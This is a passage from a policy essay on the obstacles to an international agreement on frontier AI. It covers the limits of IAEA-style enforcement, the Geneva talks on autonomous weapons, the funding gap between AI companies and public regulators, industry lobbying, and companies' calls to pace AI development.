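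The memo lists three obstacles. Many governments would not trust an American guarantee, especially after June. Only countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, could get good terms. And commitments about catastrophic risk would mean little to governments that think the risk is remote. The last obstacle is perhaps the easiest to overcome, because a government can accept a condition in exchange for access even if it doesn't share the concern behind it.

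A larger problem is that these conditions would restrain the buyer, while much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the developer. Nuclear inspections make sense because the buyer might build a bomb. Rules for AI customers can prevent theft, smuggling and misuse, but they can't make a developer in California train its models or decide when to release them more carefully.

Customers would have to set their own conditions. Governments that bought AI together could require each developer to share its safety tests and report serious failures within a fixed time. Developers already give some outside institutes early access for testing. These requirements would begin as terms in a contract with a company, but the governments could make them an obligation between states by including them in their access agreements with the United States. The US administration might accept terms from a large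 customer that it would reject from a regulator.

Such an agreement would also have to cover future suspensions. Leicht wants import contracts to make supply dependable, but a guarantee of uninterrupted access could keep a dangerous model running after its developer or government had good reason to withdraw it. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Japan or Canada might accept that Washington can switch off a model in an evening if the agreement required Washington to explain the decision within a few days, show their experts the evidence, and restore access to their hospitals and power companies on the same terms as American ones.

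## What can international bodies enforce?

Most treaties have no body that can force governments to comply. When a government breaks one, the other members have to decide whether the breach matters enough to respond, and they often decide that it doesn't.

A treaty can require its members to report on their own activities or admit inspectors, which helps others notice a breach. They can then withhold money, technology or voting rights from the offender, or restrict its trade. The UN Security Council can go further and order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The Council therefore can't punish either of the countries that a cap on frontier training would mainly restrain.

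Some penalties work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine anyone, but banks become warier of doing business in the listed countries, and governments often change their laws to get off the list. This works because almost every country needs foreign banks. A similar list might work for AI as long as most countries buy chips from the same few suppliers, but it would put little pressure on the suppliers' own governments.

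### How nuclear inspections work

People who want an international inspectorate for AI often take the IAEA as their model. It has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, of which it spends more than a third on verification.

The IAEA's right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states. Its statute allows it to inspect a country's nuclear activities when that country asks, with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign an inspection agreement. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. More than 140 countries have also accepted a stronger agreement, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice.

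If the inspectors find something wrong, they report it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries and supervises the inspections, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). It decides most questions by simple majority, so no country has a veto. It can tell a state to correct a breach, and it must report the breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

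The book chapter *IAEA safeguards sanctions* lists the IAEA's own penalties as suspending, ending or withdrawing nuclear assistance. These have little effect on a country that can manage without the help. Stronger penalties are up to the UN Security Council or governments acting alone.

### Iran

Iran's case shows how far these powers reach. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with 8 abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

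Russia and China could not stop that vote, but either can veto the new sanctions that would normally follow. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic for that reason.

Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening more attacks, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Inspectors should check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have not seen it since June 2025, and that four Western governments complained in November that the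 agency had lost track of it.

The inspectors had done their job reasonably well, since they found the traces and kept asking about them for years. The failure came afterwards, when force damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that other governments relied on to know where the uranium was. The same problem threatens the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows members to bomb a data centre as a last resort. Model weights are much easier to move than uranium, and a government under attack would have strong reason to copy them and then expel the inspectors.

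Enforcement was also slow when the great powers agreed. In Iran's first referral, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the IAEA's Board found a breach in September 2005 and in February 2006 asked for a report to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December, 15 months after the finding. By comparison, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a training run at the highest proposed cap in four months.

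Negotiators can speed up penalties by agreeing on them in advance. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any of the other parties could complain of a serious breach, and the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Because the vote was on continuing the suspension, a veto could only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not block this with their vetoes, but they refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure could not make them comply.

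An AI treaty could include a similar rule. For instance, the other side's limits could lapse automatically 30 days after inspectors report a breach.

A more important limit for AI is that the nuclear system exists mainly to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors. A cap on frontier AI would have to restrain the countries that are furthest ahead. The American-Soviet missile treaties, which needed no international agency, are a better precedent for that.

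### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It does not appear to have received the required ratifications by mid-2026.

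Its members promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of these systems and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Each government must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with those rights, but it decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but they may choose their own measures. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research and development on unreleased systems, so a company could train a frontier model in a country that had ratified the convention and have almost no obligations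 under it until release.

Members must report on what they have done, and their conference discusses how the convention is working. If two members disagree about what it means, they should negotiate. Nobody inspects members or imposes penalties. But governments must set up oversight at home, and a national court or regulator could give the obligations more force than the conference can.

The convention is good evidence that Western governments will accept legal duties on AI, but not that they will accept limits on the technology they compete over. The United States signed it under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has given no sign that it will seek ratification.

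### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's new AI bodies have no enforcement powers, by design. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They are to publish a yearly report that summarises the evidence on AI's benefits and risks without recommending policies. Military AI is outside their mandate.

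The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss that evidence. Its sessions end with a summary by the chairs that does not commit participants to anything.

The General Assembly was able to create these bodies because it can decide by majority vote. It appointed the panel in February 2026 even though the United States voted against doing so. But most of what the Assembly can do by majority vote is recommend, study and discuss, and it can't make the United States admit an inspector or change a law.

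The panel could still help reduce the disagreement over basic facts that Chatham House describes as an obstacle. If Chinese and American scientists signed the same account of what frontier models can do, negotiators would have a shared starting point. But the panel depends on published research and on what developers choose to share. It can't demand access to unreleased models, where disagreements are likely to be sharpest.

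### The network of AI institutes

Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

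The international network of AI safety institutes has no treaty and no legal powers. Its members compare methods and test models together, partly to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. The British and American institutes mostly rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. The EU's AI Office is an exception, because the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

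The network does have people who know how to test a frontier model. The IAEA sends many of its samples to laboratories in member countries, and an AI inspectorate could use national institutes in a similar way. But China is not a member, so the network's institutes could not easily serve as neutral testers in a dispute between China and the United States.

### How consensus works: the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

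The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each binding only on the states that accept it. In 2013 its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met each year from 2014 to 2016, and then the members set up a formal group, which has met yearly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

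The pace has been slow. In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on its elements. These require commanders to limit where and for how long such a weapon operates, and state that responsibility for using it can't pass to a machine. But the group could not agree on which weapons to ban.

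The convention's 128 members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the outcome.

| | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
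| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision of 21 November | A document whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Most members wanted more than they got. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Support for a binding text was narrower. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed or were open to negotiating one.

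Any single member of the convention can block a decision by objecting. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the meeting, and the members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in the closed sessions of the last two days. The members began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By Thursday evening they had put its main terms in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed words. During Friday night, "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the members had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

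Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and bases some of this account on conversations in the corridors. The official record doesn't name the countries that objected. But *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, also attributes the weak result to Russia and lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

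Consensus is hard to reach in large groups because a single objection can block a text. If each of 128 governments independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99^128, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would almost certainly pass. The figure is only an illustration, because real governments influence each other and a small state may not dare to block a text alone. A consensus rule makes no difference to a treaty between two countries, since both would have to agree anyway.

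The members did agree to expand the group's task. It must now write the document itself, rather than only list what might go in it, and recommend whether to make it binding. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because the group also works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028 just as easily.

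### Is a non-binding text better?

The American delegation argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The delegation also said that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise maintained that the existing laws of war were enough.

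Treaties can be flexible, although the concern about their speed is fair. If members of the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can tighten its schedule for phasing out chemicals by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds every member without new ratification. A protocol on weapons could put its technical rules in an annex that members could amend by a similar procedure. It is unclear whether the great powers would accept being outvoted.

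The point about existing law is weaker, because that law forbids attacks on civilians but leaves open how much a commander must know about what a machine will do. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. A general rule against indiscriminate attacks doesn't specify which weapons these are.

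Trump and Xi agreed two days before the Geneva decision that humans should take part in military decisions, according to Bessent. The American position in Geneva is consistent with that agreement, because a government can favour a practice and still refuse a legal duty to follow it.

### Could the majority go elsewhere?

After members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only on weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada and its allies concluded a ban outside the convention in 1997. Some observers now suggest doing the same for autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of that treaty, as they have with the landmine ban. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules had to include the countries with the most advanced technology.

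States can also get around a veto by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. A week later its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it but later announced that it would not ratify, and Russia never signed. A majority can therefore adopt a treaty over a minority's objections, but it cannot make a great power join.

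The convention has produced binding rules by consensus before. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. It now has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The powers were willing to give up these lasers, which they did not much want. The same consensus rule applied in 2026, but they are unwilling to give up autonomous weapons while Russia and Ukraine are fighting a war with drones.

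### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI avoids the consensus rule because each government decides for itself whether to endorse the final text, but none of the texts is binding. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed the text at the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and both the United States and China declined. Kenya will host the fourth in April 2027.

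Dropping the consensus rule let other countries keep a stronger text, but the two great powers that matter most for military AI still did not join.

### Withdrawals, money and staff

The United States has been leaving international bodies. In January 2026 it completed its exit from the World Health Organization, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other organisations. These included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the closest model for the UN's AI panel. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, which wrote the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, at the end of December.

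The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and owed more than $2 billion toward it in early 2026. The General Assembly cut that budget by about 7% for 2026, to $3.45 billion. Chatham House argues that such cuts widen the gap between the UN's technical capacity and the pace of AI. The cuts will make it harder for the UN to hire engineers, whom AI companies can pay far more.

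Some useful international bodies cost little. The Geneva group's ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700, and the members agreed to add one full-time employee to the office that supports the convention. More money would pay for more meetings, but it would not have changed Russia's position. An AI inspectorate would need much more money, partly for its own computers, but even the IAEA's regular budget is small by the standards of the AI industry.

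The United States has also been selective in its withdrawals, and it supports a strong inspectorate when inspections restrain other countries. It has stayed in the IAEA, pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and sponsored the resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council.

### Do states keep these bodies weak on purpose?

A common reply to Chatham House is that weak institutions result from rivalry and should not count as a separate obstacle. Governments wrote the rules of these bodies, and the powerful ones made sure that the rules could not easily bind them. When an institution gains real power over them, they can take it away. The World Trade Organization's appeal court could issue binding rulings against any member. The United States thought the court had gone too far and blocked the appointment of new judges, and the court stopped working in December 2019 because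 too few judges were left.

The history of the IAEA supports this view. The agency gained its main powers after the United States and the Soviet Union decided, in the middle of the Cold War, that they didn't want more countries to have the bomb. A better-funded UN could not make Washington and Beijing limit frontier AI against their will, but if they wanted to limit it, they could inspect each other directly or give an agency the powers to do it.

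Rivalry between the United States and China is only one obstacle. Brazil is on good terms with both, yet it has refused the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement for almost 30 years, partly to protect its enrichment technology. Russia, which is far behind in frontier AI, was the most stubborn opponent in Geneva. Under a consensus rule, a third country might still block an agreement between the two leaders in AI over a different dispute.

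Some people reply that weak bodies are worth having because they can grow stronger. These bodies set standards that governments later put into law, and they collect facts that governments would not share with each other. The IAEA inspected very little in its first years. After the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting, and by 1997 its members had agreed on stronger inspection rules. Because the IAEA already had trained staff, governments could extend its powers instead of building a new agency.

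That is a reason to fund the AI panel and the institutes now, though it doesn't guarantee they will follow the same course. The League of Nations had capable staff and rules on sanctions, but it failed in the 1930s when Japan and Italy attacked other members and the remaining powers would not make the sacrifices needed to stop them.

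## Does private money outweigh the public capacity to regulate?

International inspectors would have to get much of their expertise from national agencies, but few of these can test a frontier model, and those that can are small. Wilkinson and colleagues treat this weakness as a separate obstacle to an agreement, though the spending figures they use to show it come from different years and measure different things.

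### What the figures measure

Wilkinson and colleagues take their figure of $527 billion for hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 from a Goldman Sachs article of December 2025. Capital spending covers lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The forecast is already far too low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have told investors and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion of that between July and September.

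Spending totals depend on which companies an analyst includes and how leases are treated. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly $800 billion from the data firm FactSet, which counts finance leases and customers' prepayments. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes only about three-quarters of the spending it forecast to AI, and the rest to ordinary cloud services.

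The US government's AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

| Item | Amount | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
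| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $527 billion | Forecast from December 2025 | Goldman Sachs, cited by Wilkinson and colleagues |
| The same, five US companies, 2026 | Over $700 billion | Forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Brookings, which names no source |
| The same, four US companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Guidance to investors, without Oracle | The companies, added up by Fitzgerald |
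| US private AI investment, 2025 | About $286 billion | Investors' money for private AI companies | Stanford AI Index, cited by Brookings |
| Chinese private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | The same, without much state-directed funding | Stanford AI Index, cited by Brookings |
| Chinese AI investment, 2025 | $98 billion | Forecast of capital spending, including the state's | Bank of America, by way of a news site cited by Wilkinson and colleagues |
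| Enforcing the EU's AI Act | €1 billion, no period given | "Enforcement and implementation" | Wilkinson and colleagues, who name no source |
| EU AI Office, from 2024 | About €46.5 million | Start-up funding, not a yearly budget | European Commission, as reported at the time |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Roughly $80 million a year | Whole budget | Implied by ABC News |
| CAISSI, 2026 | $10 million a year | Whole budget | Congress, reported by ABC News |

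The two Chinese figures differ so much because they measure different kinds of spending. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, counts what investors put into private AI companies. It leaves out what Alibaba or Tencent spends on its own data centres, and much of what the state spends. The $98 billion is the top of the range that Bank of America forecast for all Chinese capital spending on AI, and the bank expected more than half of that to come from the government.

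Wilkinson and colleagues compare the $98 billion forecast for China with an American figure for 2024 that leaves out the hyperscalers' own construction, which makes the two countries look more equal than they are. By Stanford's measure, the United States invested 23 times as much as China in 2025. If IEEE ComSoc's growth rate is right, the five biggest American companies alone spent about $440 billion on capital investment that year, four and a half times the Chinese forecast.

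The EU's €1 billion is the least reliable number in the comparison. The AI Act sets aside no such sum. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a programme of about €1 billion to encourage businesses and public services to use AI. If Wilkinson and colleagues meant that programme, the money pays for promoting AI, and they greatly overestimated the regulators' share.

### How much does a regulator need?

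At their latest rate, the four companies spend CAISSI's yearly budget about every six minutes. Regulators in other industries also have small budgets compared with the businesses they oversee, so this gap alone doesn't show that CAISSI is too small. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, spends about $7 billion a year and regulates products on which Americans spend more than $3.5 trillion, or about $500 for every dollar of its budget.

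If an AI regulator's budget were as large relative to the four companies' capital spending as the FDA's is relative to consumer sales of the products it regulates, it would be about $1.5 billion a year. CAISI has $10 million, or one dollar for every $73,000 the companies spend. Capital spending isn't directly comparable to consumer sales, and the FDA has to inspect thousands of factories, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. An AI regulator could therefore manage with much less than $1.5 billion, but $10 million is still low.

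The United States could easily afford more. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, 500 times CAISSI's budget (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An international inspectorate with the IAEA's budget would cost less than 0.1% of what the four companies are investing this year.

Some officials and members of Congress want to spend more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the next fiscal year and 34 new posts for AI work (House Science Committee, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026). A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026). In late June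 the science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre permanently in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

Companies could also fund their regulator through fees. Fees from drug and device makers cover nearly half of the FDA's budget. A fee of 0.1% on the four companies' capital spending would raise about $730 million. A regulator that depends on fees may hesitate to offend the companies that pay them, but fixing the rate in law gives those companies little chance to threaten its funding.

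### What would the money buy?

A regulator needs people who could get a job at the companies it regulates. Hiring 200 of them at $400,000 each, a modest salary by the standards of frontier developers, would cost $80 million a year, the British institute's whole budget. The institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. In the United States, the ordinary civil-service scale stops just below $200,000, so a bigger budget would not be enough unless Congress also allowed higher pay, as it has for bank and securities regulators.

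CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, but it can still be expensive. If a test sets an AI agent 1,000 tasks, repeats each ten times and costs $20 a run, it costs $200,000. Running ten such tests on each of ten models every year would cost $20 million annually, twice CAISI's budget. Britain can do more because it has built public supercomputers that its AI Security Institute may use. But even a rich government needs developers' cooperation to test models that only they can run.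 Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package gives the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, though the announcement does not say over how many years.

Existing public bodies fall furthest short on legal access to AI systems. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their release, and a minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of a handful of organisations to have had early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but it had that access because Anthropic agreed. When an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most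 AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, a hospital regulator can stop a hospital from using a bad model, but nobody can make the developer submit the model for testing before it is finished.

The European Commission has only been able to fine uncooperative developers since August 2026, and its office is still young. Britain has experienced testers, but they have no legal powers. The United States, which hosts most of the developers, doesn't have enough testing experience or legal power.

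How much the gap between private money and public capacity matters to an agreement depends on its terms. An agency could collect accident reports with a small staff if the law required companies to send them. A cap on training compute mainly requires inspectors who can count chips and read power meters, and governments could train them faster than they could recruit experts on dangerous capabilities. A ban on models with certain abilities would be much more demanding, because every dispute about compliance would depend on tests that few public bodies can run.

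### Lobbying and elections

More money for regulators would not stop companies from trying to prevent an agreement. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The estimate comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and based the figure on companies' own entries in the EU's register. It covers all the industry's lobbying, including on competition law and privacy, so the share spent on AI is unknown. Meta reported spending about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI reported about $1.8 million, up from $260,000 the year before.

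The effect of private money is harder to show. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, citing competitiveness. Both countries had AI companies that also wanted weaker rules, but the governments had their own reasons to want those companies to succeed. The final Act still placed duties on developers of the most capable models.

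California offers a clearer test. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe and answer for failures in court. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it, saying it regulated models by their size rather than their use. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Industry opposition may have helped to defeat the stricter bill, but California still passed reporting requirements.

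Companies have also lost policy fights. Several supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft has since revived the idea and would override state laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

Election spending has grown faster than lobbying. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Such money may not change many votes in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average,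 no effect on whom people chose. Advertising can matter more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. The spending may also work without persuading any voters, if members of Congress avoid the subject for fear of having millions spent against them.

Industry pressure on a treaty would count most in the United States Senate, where a minority of senators can block ratification. The tobacco industry fought the World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control for years. Governments adopted it in 2003 anyway, and more than 180 countries have joined, but no American president has sent it to the Senate. An AI treaty could survive the absence of most other countries more easily than the absence of the United States.

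### Growth that depends on AI

Governments may protect AI investment even if nobody lobbies them. The four companies' capital spending this year equals more than 2% of the American economy, though they spend some of it abroad. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates what the country would lose in a slowdown, because many of the chips are imports, which add nothing to American output, and because without the boom in data centres other businesses would have used some of the money and electricity. Still, few presidents would risk a recession to guard against a danger they consider remote.

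The companies have also promised to spend much more. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have commitments of over $3 trillion for leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Some of these run for decades. IEEE ComSoc reports that the companies increasingly borrow to build, which makes a sudden halt more dangerous because a borrower, unlike a company that builds from its profits, has to keep paying after it stops.

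Data centres would still be used under a cap on training, because running existing models takes a great deal of computing. But the cap would hurt investors who had paid for better models that developers could no longer build. A government could reduce the damage by announcing a cap well in advance or by setting it somewhat above the current frontier. If it waits, each year of building will add to the number of lenders, pension funds and towns that would lose from a cap.

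### Who knows what the models can do?

Developers also have influence because they know more about their models than anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on testers whom the companies choose. This is overstated, given the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute accepts the companies' money for some research. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on keeping AI under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. There is no public evidence that this money has softened the institute's findings.

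Aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, partly because it had too few experts of its own. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency a change to the software that could push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

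In arms control, governments knew more about their missiles than any contractor did. American negotiators on AI would need OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to tell them which limits were safe and which violations were serious, and each company would stand to gain or lose from the answer. Other governments would know this and might doubt the American position even when it was right.

Secrecy can also come from the government. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and ABC News reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now shape its findings, while others think the White House could bring it more money and attention. The industry does not seem to have demanded that the centre stop publishing, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more support.

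### Companies that ask for limits

Some support for regulating AI comes from within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They are a small part of the industry's workforce, but the shortage of experts makes it hard for companies to ignore them, just as it makes it hard for governments to hire them.

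Dario Amodei then called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a possible law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

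David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge is plausible for parts of the plan. If assessments and tests cost $20 million a model, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. A law that applied only to the most capable models would avoid most of this problem, since small companies don't build them.

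The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to help with their research. They could also lose their lead over China, which Raschka estimated at about three months, because each round could bring Chinese developers closer unless they waited too. A company that wants such a rule at home therefore has a commercial reason to want an international agreement as well.

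Investment plans are a poor test of whether AI companies want a slowdown, because a chief executive who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would still invest while rivals did. Sacks could point out that none of the four biggest spenders has cut its plans to slow AI down. According to Fitzgerald, between July and October Google left its forecast unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft spent less only because suppliers were late. A better test is whether these companies lobby for a particular bill that would bind them, and spend money to pass it as others do to defeat such bills.

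The plan also depends on public capacity that the United States lacks. Somebody would have to place evaluators in each laboratory and decide when a training run was too risky, and CAISSI could not do that on $10 million a year. For now the administration relies on the companies' promises. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the government has not said how it will check compliance.

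### Could the companies slow down without a treaty?

American competition law is an obstacle to companies that want to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could count as such a restraint. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

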